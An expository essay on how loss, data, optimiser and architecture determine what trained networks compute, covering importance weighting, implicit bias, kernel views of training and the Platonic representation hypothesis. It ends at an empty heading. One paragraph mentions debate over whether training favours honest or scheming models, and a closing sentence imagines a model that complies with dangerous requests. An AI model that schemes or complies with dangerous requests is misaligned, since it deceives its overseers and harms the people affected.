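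The identity also explains why Gneiting's pessimist wins under absolute percentage error. This measure is absolute error with a weight of 1/y, so it amounts to absolute error on data in which small answers appear more often. For example, if the answers are 1, 5, 5 and 5, the weights are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which is like having five copies of the 1 and one of each 5. The median of those eight numbers is 1, although three of the four real answers were 5. Gneiting reports three surveys in which 44% to 52% of responding businesses and organisations used absolute percentage error to judge forecasts, and he warns that it favours severe underestimates.

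More elaborate losses can also be moved into the data. Autor and colleagues define a loss for cases in which some wrong labels are less harmful than others. For each training example, it adds up the ordinary losses on all the possible labels, each weighted by how useful that label would be given the true one. This is the same as the ordinary loss on several copies of the example, each with a different label and the corresponding weight. If calling a case of pneumonia "bronchitis" is half as useful as the right diagnosis, then each pneumonia scan appears once with the label "pneumonia" and again, at half weight, with the label "bronchitis".

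Engineers can make a similar exchange for the penalty on large parameters. Suppose that each time a line θ₀ + θ₁x meets an example, random noise with mean zero and variance s² shifts the input. Averaged over the noise, the squared error becomes

(y − θ₀ − θ₁x)² + s²θ₁²

which is the old squared error plus a penalty on the slope. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5), noise with a variance of 1 flattens the best line from y = 2.5x − 0.5 to y = x + 1. The engineer has changed only the inputs, and the result is the same as adding the penalty to the objective by hand. For curved functions the match is approximate. Small noise then acts like a penalty on steepness near the examples, provided that the function already fits well.

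Changing the data can replace a change of loss more fully than the reverse, though. Anyone who knows the best prediction at an input under any given loss can replace all the answers there with that number, and minimising squared error will then give the same prediction. But if every answer at an input is 10, no loss that is lowest for a correct prediction will make 3 the best prediction. This asymmetry is a better argument for Davis's emphasis on data than his remark about meaning.

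### Weights that wear off

The two-line argument is about which function has the lowest objective, but a training run may end at a function where the weights make no difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 training images of each animal from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data under each of 17 relative weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256.

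Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end the effect had vanished for most settings. Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images, taking a majority vote over nine random starts for each setting. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 settings gave the same label. Among networks with the same weights and different random starts, the figure was 78%. Voting removes some of the randomness, which somewhat inflates the first figure. A huge change in weight seems to have mattered no more than a change in the random start.

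The weights' effect fades partly because these networks classify every training image correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trade against each other. In one experiment, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, which makes the true classes overlap, so the weights should affect the best prediction over the whole distribution. The weights still had little lasting effect, because the network fitted the flipped labels too. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical account of the fading, based on which solutions gradient descent favours.

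Unlike weighting, removing images had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the trained network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This is consistent with the exchange, because the identity equates a weight with repeated copies, which add no new images. Deleting images removes points that the network would otherwise have had to fit. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the final network may depend only on where the training examples lie and not on how densely they are packed.

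How much this matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model, on paraphrase recognition. Engineers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to fade. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, but the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, which engineers choose for other reasons. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats Byrd and Lipton's finding and describes attempts to have networks learn the weights during training.

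### Costs that work better after training

Autor and colleagues found a different failure, in which the weights do affect the model but make its predictions worse even by the weighted standard. From a public collection of chest X-rays, they kept the 91,324 images with a single label. They trained a 121-layer network to name the condition, counting pneumonia 99 times as heavily as any other class. They also trained the same network with ordinary log loss and adjusted its probabilities afterwards.

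The adjustment multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. A 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50%, because 99 × 0.01 equals 1 × 0.99. If the original probability was right, the adjusted one is the best prediction under the weighted loss, so with perfect learning the two methods would give the same output.

In practice they differed. The second test used a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The extra weight went to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over five training runs. A lower weighted loss is better, and so is a higher utility, which counts correct classifications with the same weights.

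| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | **0.749** | 0.292 | **0.309** |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | **0.383** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | **0.347** | 0.355 | **0.363** |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | **0.211** | 0.597 | 0.597 |
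| Cat | 0.033 | **0.024** | 0.988 | **0.989** |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | **0.159** | 0.960 | **0.969** |

For every class except infiltration (a shadow on the lung), the worst run with adjustment after training had a lower weighted loss than the best run with weights during training. The gains in utility were smaller, and two of the conditions showed none. Each figure comes from the point in training when the model did best on the test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in use. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only the 99:1 ratio, apart from one test with weights that balance the classes. In an earlier study that treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, three of its four authors found an effect too small to matter much.

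Without the adjustment, ordinary training did clearly worse by the weighted standard than training with the weights. The weights therefore still matter, but the result suggests applying them to the model's probabilities instead of to its training, which is possible because log loss is proper. A hospital that later revises its weights can then repeat the adjustment without retraining the network.

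Autor and colleagues explain the result through incentives, as if the network first learned probabilities and then chose what to report. With a weight of 99, a 10% chance of pneumonia leads to a prediction of 92%, and a 50% chance leads to 99%. Because these predictions are so close, the network has little incentive to learn to tell the two cases apart. This explanation seems right for middling probabilities. But only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and at low probabilities the weights push predictions apart, with 0.1% becoming 9% and 1% becoming 50%. Autor and colleagues concede that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities.

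A simpler possible explanation is that roughly 200 pneumonia images carry nearly a quarter of the total weight in training, so chance features of those images strongly influence the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument, that unweighted estimates are often more precise. They reply that if this were the explanation, ordinary training should do better even without the adjustment. The reply isn't convincing, because the weighted and unweighted networks estimate different quantities, and their precision can't be compared until one is converted into the other.

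Both explanations would also apply if the weighting were done by repeating examples in the data. Showing the network 99 copies of every pneumonia scan sets up the same objective as multiplying the loss on those scans by 99, so it should bring no improvement, though the paper did not test this.

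## How gradient descent turns loss and data into one function

When a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters usually fit every example exactly. They all have the same training loss, but they can give different predictions for any input outside the data. The loss and the data don't distinguish between these settings, so the one that training reaches depends on where the parameters started, how the architecture turns parameters into predictions, and how the optimiser takes its steps.

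### Many functions with the same training loss

Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of a deep learning course at MIT, uses the term *version space* for the set of functions that fit the training data perfectly. One such function is a lookup table, which has zero training loss because it returns the stored answer for every training input, but returns something useless for any other input.

Real networks can represent functions this bad. Isola shows 2017 results from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10. With the real labels and none of the usual measures against overfitting, the network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. A network this flexible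 could presumably also fit all the real training labels and still get the test images wrong. An engineer could produce such a function by adding the test images to the training set with wrong labels.

Training data alone cannot rule out that a function that fits it is wrong on unseen inputs. Suppose three yes-or-no questions remain unseen. They have eight possible sets of answers, and any three predictions get an average of 1.5 answers right across the eight. If all eight sets are equally likely, no way of learning from the training data beats tossing a coin. Theorists call this *no free lunch*. A learner does better only if some sets of answers are more likely than others and its *inductive bias* favours the likely ones. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

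### One training point

A model with two weights shows where such a bias can come from. Suppose it predicts f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is the slope of the loss at the current prediction, multiplied by the input (1, 2). Every step of gradient descent therefore changes the second weight by twice as much as the first. The weights reach a perfect fit at (1, 2) if they start from (0, 0), and at (3.4, 0.8) if they start from (3, 0), where the model already predicts 3. On the new input (1, 0), the model predicts 1 with the first pair of fitted weights and 3.4 with the second pair.

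Replacing squared error with the fourth power of the error would change how fast the weights move but not their direction, so they would end in the same place. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that if gradient descent fits a linear model to its data perfectly, it reaches the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, for any loss whose only minimum is at the correct answer. Changing the step size or using a random part of the data for each step doesn't change the endpoint either.

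The kind of step does make a difference. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's derivative. In this example the second weight's derivative is always twice the first's, so after the division both weights move by the same amount (ignoring a tiny constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero).

| Starting weights | Gradient descent ends at | Prediction on (1, 0) | Adam ends at | Prediction on (1, 0) |
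|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 | (3.67, 0.67) | 3.67 |

All four models have zero loss on the same data. Gunasekar and colleagues used the same input, with the answer 1, to show that under some other optimisers even the step size changes the endpoint.

### How a step on one input changes the prediction on another

The same reasoning works for any model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters. Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the prediction at x, one for each parameter, and ℓ′ for the slope of the loss as the prediction changes. If the steps are very small, the parameters move at the rate

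dθ/dt = −Σ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples. (Dividing by the number of examples would only slow everything down equally.) The prediction at some other input x changes because the parameters change, at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Putting the two together gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

K multiplies the two lists of derivatives entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the parameters that affect the prediction at xᵢ also affect the prediction at x in the same direction. In the two-weight model, ∇f(x) is x, so K between (1, 0) and (1, 2) is 1, while K between (1, 2) and itself is 5. The prediction on the new input, (1, 0), therefore moves a fifth as far as the prediction on the training input, (1, 2). Starting from weights (0, 0), the training prediction rises by 5 and the new one by 1, and starting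 from (3, 0), they rise by 2 and 0.4.

The loss function enters this formula only through its slope at the training points, so no term contains the loss at a new input x. The correct answers enter through the same slopes, and the training inputs enter through both the slopes and K. The architecture determines K for given parameters, and the starting parameters determine the initial prediction. So "minimises squared error" describes what a model does on the training inputs. Training changes the prediction at a new input only as a side effect of corrections at the training inputs, passed on through K.

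The earlier cubic curves, which all fit (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) but predict 12 + 6c at x = 3, show how much K can matter. If an engineer writes the cubic as a + bx + dx² + ex³ and starts gradient descent with all four parameters at zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest parameters, which has c = 11/28 and predicts about 14.4. The engineer could instead write the same family as a + bx + dx² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2). The last term is zero at all three training inputs, so gradient descent leaves c at zero and the model predicts 12. The two cases have the same loss, data, family of functions and starting function, and differ only in how the parameters describe the curve.

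The formula also shows that the choice of loss can matter again when there are several training points, because the slopes decide how strongly each example affects a step. If two predictions are off by 1 and 3, squared error gives the larger miss 3 times the influence of the smaller one, and the fourth power gives it 27 times. In a linear model K never changes, and the different routes still end at the same perfect fit. In a neural network K depends on the current parameters, so two losses with the same minimisers can take different routes and produce different functions.

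### Networks as kernel machines

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler gave K its name in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that in a network with infinitely wide layers, the kernel settles to a fixed value that depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the random starting parameters, and that it stays the same throughout training. A fixed kernel can be calculated without training the network, and the formula then gives the prediction for any input.

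For squared error, the fixed kernel also determines the order in which the network learns. The difference between the starting function and the correct answers is a sum of patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. Patterns on which the kernel puts more weight shrink faster. Stopping training early therefore gives a function that fits the fast patterns but mostly not the slow ones, which may be noise. Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on points around a circle and on handwritten digits, and found that wide networks behaved much like the infinite-width limit.

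In networks of ordinary width, by contrast, K changes during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that the best networks clearly outperform the corresponding fixed-kernel models. In a trained network, the inner units learn to respond to useful features of the input. Many researchers consider this the main achievement of deep learning, and a fixed kernel leaves it out. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* describes another way of taking the infinite-width limit, in which features do change. This version is so hard to compute that experiments have been confined to networks with very few layers or with linear units.

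Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, let the kernel change during training and added up its effects from start to finish. The final prediction at x is the starting prediction plus a contribution from each training example. The size of each contribution depends on the *path kernel*, the total of K(x, xᵢ) along the parameters' path during training. Domingos concluded that a deep network's parameters are a superposition of the training examples, and that the network is approximately a *kernel machine*, an older kind of model that stores training examples and answers a query by comparing it with them. This is probably the closest mathematical result to Davis's line that "the model is the dataset".

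A kernel machine's prediction has the form b + Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ). In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object that the coefficients aᵢ must not depend on x, but in Domingos's result they do. Each one is an average of the loss slope over training, weighted by K(x, xᵢ) at each moment. Domingos admits this dependence in a remark after the proof. The concession is serious because almost any function has this form if the coefficients can change with x. One can divide the function by the kernel at a single training example and use the result as that example's coefficient. Calling Domingos's result a kernel machine therefore adds little to the path formula it came from.

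Others tried to repair the claim. Chen and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021), obtained fixed coefficients by assuming that the loss slope at each training point never changes sign, so that no prediction ever overshoots its answer. Bell and colleagues reply that the resulting measure of similarity may not be symmetric, which a kernel must be. They get an exact result for classifiers trained with realistic step sizes by treating the network's last stage, which converts scores into log probabilities, as part of the model. This makes the slope of log loss constant, but the resulting kernel treats training inputs and new inputs differently and may jump between them. Courtois and colleagues offer a more modest reading in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), in which the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at every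 moment and the finished network is what those changes add up to.

The formula doesn't support Domingos's larger conclusion that deep learning does not really discover new representations of the data. It holds for any differentiable model, including one whose parameters come to carry out a search through chess moves, so it can't show that a network contains no such search. The similarity measure K is not part of the dataset, and it changes as the network's features develop. If a network has learned to recognise something new, that would appear in the formula through K.

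### Classifiers and the widest margin

The result about the nearest perfect fit requires a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite prediction. Log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, has no such minimum. Suppose the single training input (1, 2) has the label "yes" instead of the answer 5, and the model's score for "yes" is s = w₁ + 2w₂. The log loss is then log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps moving the weights in the direction (1, 2) and they grow without limit.

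This eventually cancels the effect of the starting weights. Take the new input (1, −1), where a positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". Starting from (0, 0), the model outputs "no" after the first step. Starting from (3, 0), its score is initially 3, so it outputs "yes", but this changes to "no" when the weights pass (6, 6). Under squared error, the difference between the two starts was permanent.

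Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers whose training examples a flat boundary can separate without mistakes. From any starting point, the direction of the weights approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest training examples. Nobody put the margin into the objective. It comes from the shape of the loss, whose slope shrinks exponentially as the score rises. An example with a score of 10 affects the next step about 22,000 times as strongly as one with a score of 20. As all the scores grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still have any influence, and the steps push the boundary away from them. (Multiplying an example's loss by 99 only offsets a difference of 4.6 in score, which helps explain why importance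 weights wear off in long training.)

The loss matters here in a way that it did not for the answer 5. With squared error on the same labels, gradient descent would stop at a finite fit near its starting point, while any loss with an exponential tail leads it to the widest margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which tails are enough. Soudry and colleagues stress that the optimiser matters too. The widest margin depends on how distance is measured, and changing one weight at a time leads to the widest margin under a different measure. Switching to Adam also changes which solution training favours.

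Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the training loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. In the example with the start at (3, 0), the flip from "yes" to "no" takes about 13 million steps of size 1, and by then the training loss is about 0.000000015. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training a classifier that already makes no mistakes. A real training run may also stop long before it gets close to the direction the theorem predicts.

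Later work extended the result to some deep networks. *Position* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li proved a similar tendency in 2020 for homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters together scales the output by a fixed power. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, they also saw margins grow after the networks had classified every training example correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the maximum-margin solution for classifiers as the counterpart of the smallest-weights solution for linear regression. The theory fits language models less well. They are usually trained on most of their data only a few times, and their loss ends well above zero, partly because the same words can continue in different ways.

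### The effect of taking finite steps

The formula for df(x)/dt assumes infinitely small steps, and real ones overshoot slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out what the overshooting does. Gradient descent with step size h stays closer to the smooth path for a modified objective than to the smooth path for the original one. The modified objective is

L(θ) + (h/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

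where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives, a measure of steepness. For L(θ) = θ²/2 and a step size of 0.1, one step multiplies θ by 0.9. Moving smoothly down the original objective for the same length of time would multiply it by 0.905, and moving down the modified one would multiply it by 0.9003.

The penalty changes the path training takes, which *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) describes as a bias towards paths with small gradients. It does not favour one perfect fit over another, because the derivatives are zero at all of them. In the linear model with one training point, the path cannot bend because every step lies along the same line. In a network, the changed path can lead to a different endpoint, often in a flatter region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little.

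Most engineers calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called *stochastic gradient descent*. Smith and colleagues extended the analysis to this case in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). The penalty then applies to the gradient of each batch, so it is large wherever those gradients point in different directions, even if they cancel out over the whole dataset.

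This result requires moderately small steps, although Barrett and Dherin's experiments suggest that the range of step sizes it allows overlaps substantially with the range used in practice. It also depends on the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that Adam's correction involves the sum of the absolute derivatives and typically hinders the reduction of that sum. An argument that the gradient penalty makes training favour flat regions therefore can't simply be carried over to language models trained with Adam.

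### What the biases favour

Researchers would like a single description of these tendencies. The most popular candidate is simplicity, but they disagree about what kind.

On one view, training favours simple programs. Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version in 1964, which predicts with the shortest program that fits the data. Nobody can compute this in general, but supporters suggest that deep learning is a workable approximation. Their evidence includes networks that researchers have decoded, such as a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face by combining waves. Isola cites a 2019 result that fits this view, in which Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that most random settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions. If simple functions take up most of the parameter space, even choosing parameters at random until they fit the data perfectly would tend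 to produce a simple function.

The parity problem from the dispute over Davis's post counts against program length as the measure, because a very short program solves it but networks still struggle to learn it from noisy examples. Supporters can answer that gradient descent builds a solution by small improvements, so it finds only programs whose unfinished versions already reduce the loss. That is plausible, but the claim then becomes that training favours programs that are easy to reach, whether or not they are short.

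Flatness is the other well-known candidate. Anyone can measure it in a trained network, but it is a property of the parameters, not of the function they compute. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂. If it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the objective is more than twice as sharply curved at (2, 0.5) as at (1, 1). Finite steps favour the flatter setting because each one shrinks the difference between θ₁² and θ₂², which infinitely small steps would leave unchanged. But both settings compute y = x, so the preference for flatness doesn't affect any prediction here. A theory based on flatness has to explain when a flatter region also contains a better function.

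In his lecture, Isola rejects most of the obvious measures of complexity. Counting parameters fails because mixing a huge network into a small one with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds millions of parameters but barely changes the function it computes. Counting the functions a network can represent fails because the network can fit random labels, so the classical bounds based on such counts guarantee nothing. He gives the size of the parameters a "maybe" and says the right measure for deep learning is still an open question.

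He also describes a bias that may not come from gradient descent. In 2023, Huh and colleagues, including Isola, found that adding layers makes a network represent inputs along fewer independent directions. This happens with random parameters, before any training, and persists after training. It happens even in purely linear networks, where extra layers don't allow any new functions. This is probably because multiplying many matrices tends to leave only a few strong directions. The architecture would therefore produce this bias even if the optimiser had none of its own.

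Guo and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests giving up the search for a network-independent measure of simplicity. They extend Domingos's path formula to stochastic gradient descent and Adam, for the average prediction and with an error proportional to the step size. Their analysis traces the mistakes that remain after training mainly to patterns that the network's own kernel cannot represent. What counts as simple would then depend on the kernel, which depends on the architecture, the data and the path training takes. This seems more faithful to the mathematics than a universal preference for short programs, but it is less useful for forecasting, because finding the kernel requires training the network. Their proof also assumes smooth units and losses, which excludes the common ReLU unit, whose response has a corner.

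The lack of an agreed measure of simplicity weakens arguments on both sides of the debate about AI risk. One person can claim that training will favour an honest model because honesty is simple, and another can claim the same about a scheming model. Unless they can measure simplicity before training, either can call whatever the network learned "simple" afterwards.

The theory is strongest for the models least like those people worry about. It predicts the endpoint of training from the starting weights, the data and the optimiser for linear models, and also for very wide networks as long as their features hardly change. For a network of ordinary size, the path formula is exact in the limit of small steps, but it needs the kernel at every moment of training, so it can explain a finished run but not predict one. It is also hard to generalise from small models about how much the starting point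 matters. In the two-weight model, two starts led to permanently different predictions. In *How a model got its weights*, however, Trott describes language models that started from different random parameters and drifted apart midway through training on the same data, after which the larger ones slowly became more alike again.

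## How far the trained model is determined by its dataset

If large models with different random starting parameters become more alike as they train on the same text, the data may matter more than anything else in the run. James Betker (2023) made a strong form of this claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that nearly every model with enough parameters and training time converges to the same point if the dataset is the same. In his examples, convolutional networks that generate images by *diffusion*, turning noise into a picture step by step, produced the same images as transformers, and models that build a picture piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, rather than the architecture, optimiser or other settings, and that names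 like ChatGPT and Claude therefore refer to datasets.

The post contains no measurements, and "the same images" presumably means images of the same kind. There is a good theoretical reason to expect some of what Betker saw. Diffusion models are usually trained with squared error, and models that generate images piece by piece with log loss, but both losses, averaged over the distribution the pictures came from, are lowest for a model that reproduces that distribution. Two models that each got close to their minimum would therefore produce similar pictures despite their different losses.

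The same reasoning also shows that the dataset doesn't fully determine the trained model. Because a training set is finite, the model with the lowest possible training objective, under either method, only reproduces the training pictures. A generator that makes new pictures has not reached that minimum, so something other than the loss and the data, such as the architecture or the point at which training stopped, must help to determine which new pictures it makes.

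### Three claims about the dataset

"It's the dataset" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the model is a function of the data when everything else stays fixed. Rerunning the same program with the same data and the same *random seed* (the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples) produces the same model, apart from tiny differences due to hardware rounding. But the model is equally a function of the seed when the data stay fixed, so this claim doesn't show which of them matters more.

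In a post, Betker asserts the *convergence claim*, which is that everything except the data stops mattering once a model is large enough and has trained for long enough.

The *comparative claim* is that, among the models people actually build, differences in data explain more of the differences in behaviour than other choices do. Whether this is true depends on which models are compared. If every company trained on identical text, the data would explain none of the differences between their models, however much it had shaped them all.

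In a later online discussion, Betker appears to have narrowed his position to something close to the comparative claim. He limited it to networks with the same basic components, and explained that by "behaviour" he meant a model's typical responses. The restriction to similar components is necessary because a network that processes each word separately can't learn how earlier words affect the next one, whatever text it trains on.

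Betker also described a bet about three models. A transformer and a Mamba model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, would train on the Pile, a large public collection of text. A second transformer would train on Reddit comments. Training would bring all three to the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Betker expected the two Pile models to give nearly identical responses on average, and the two transformers to give quite different ones. Requiring equal exam scores removes some of the differences in advance, but an experimenter could at least settle the bet.

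### The same text in different architectures

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Betker's bet, but compared losses instead of responses. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models from scratch on three collections of text: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a broader sample of the web) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. With models that others had already trained, they had more than 6,000 *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

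Each checkpoint has a loss on general text and a loss on test questions. On a graph with one loss on each axis, the checkpoints from a single training setup fall along a curve, and better models lie further down it. The curve has the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that models of this kind can reach on each set, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the checkpoints. A change to the setup can then have two different effects. It can move models along the same curve, or it can put them on a new one, so that the same loss on general text goes with a different loss on the tests.

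Changing the training text moved the models to a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. Changing the architecture or the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, had little effect. Changing the model size, the length of text the model processes at once, the random seed or the optimiser settings had almost no effect.

The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. A lower test loss means the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer.

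| Training text | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

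Switching a Mamba model's training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers its average test loss by 0.87, while the largest difference between architectures trained on the same text is 0.16. The contrast is greater on MMLU, where the two figures are 2.9 and 0.29.

Most of the data's effect, however, comes from FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages resemble the exam questions. Switching between C4 and the Pile changes a Mamba model's average by only 0.05, less than the difference between the two architectures trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text but differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, which is more than switching between C4 and the Pile changes either architecture's result. So even in this experiment, whether data or architecture matters more depends on which datasets and which test the comparison includes.

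Every model in the experiment used a standard loss function, so the results don't show how much the choice of loss matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also excluded runs with the Adam optimiser, which generally did not converge, although runs with AdamW, a close relative, did. Some ready-made models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters for reading tokens and for predicting them. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which gradually adding layers during training changed how well a low text loss carried over to other tasks.

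Two architectures that share a curve may not be equally good, since one may need far more computation to reach the same point on it. They may also give different answers. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% to the correct answers of two questions, and another gives 10% and 90%. Both have an average log loss of 1.2, but they are likely to get different questions right. Betker's bet is about similar behaviour, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether their results imply it.

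### Do networks represent the world in the same way?

Other researchers have looked for convergence inside the networks. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, its inner units produce a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on a shared representation, which reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

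They measure how similar two networks' representations are by comparing neighbours. For a picture in a collection, they list the ten other pictures with the closest representations in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned pictures, and find the picture's neighbours in the vision model and its caption's neighbours in the language model.

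Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models, although many of these models had never trained on the other kind of data. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove that representations converge in an idealised world where every observation captures everything about the event behind it.

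This hypothesis partly supports Betker's claim, because architecture and even the training objective would matter less and less as models improve. But it also weakens the claim, because the choice of dataset would matter less too, provided that each dataset is rich enough, since photographs and captions would lead models to the same representation. Betker's "it" would then be the world, and a dataset would be one of many ways to learn about it. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge if their data contain different information. For example, a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

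The agreement between language and vision models was also modest, with a score that reached only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. The networks still have something in common, because chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for a single comparison in a collection of 1,024 pairs.

Later tests narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers allow more accidental correlations, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, from which researchers usually report the most similar pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

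After this correction, the trend largely disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation remained about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

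You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison mixed up two questions: whether agreement is local or global, and whether it concerns connections or distances. They joined all the points in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models shared. Better models shared more links, so the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. The agreement weakened both locally and globally when they also required the distances to match.

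The size and quality of the collection matter too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the shared-neighbour test with about a million pairs instead of 1,024, and found that the advantage of better language models became much weaker. The larger test is harder because the ten nearest items among a million differ from the next ten only in fine details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the link with performance returns when the captions are clean and informative enough. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the shared-neighbour test among the least demanding tests of similarity.

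*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified model, built around a network with only linear layers, in which different networks can end up with perfectly matching representations. Most of the functions that minimise the objective in that model don't have matching representations, so if training reaches one that does, the loss and the data alone can't explain why.

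Similar representations are weak evidence of similar behaviour. Two language models could represent exactly the same requests as similar, while one complies with the dangerous requests and the other refuses them.

### Insecure code

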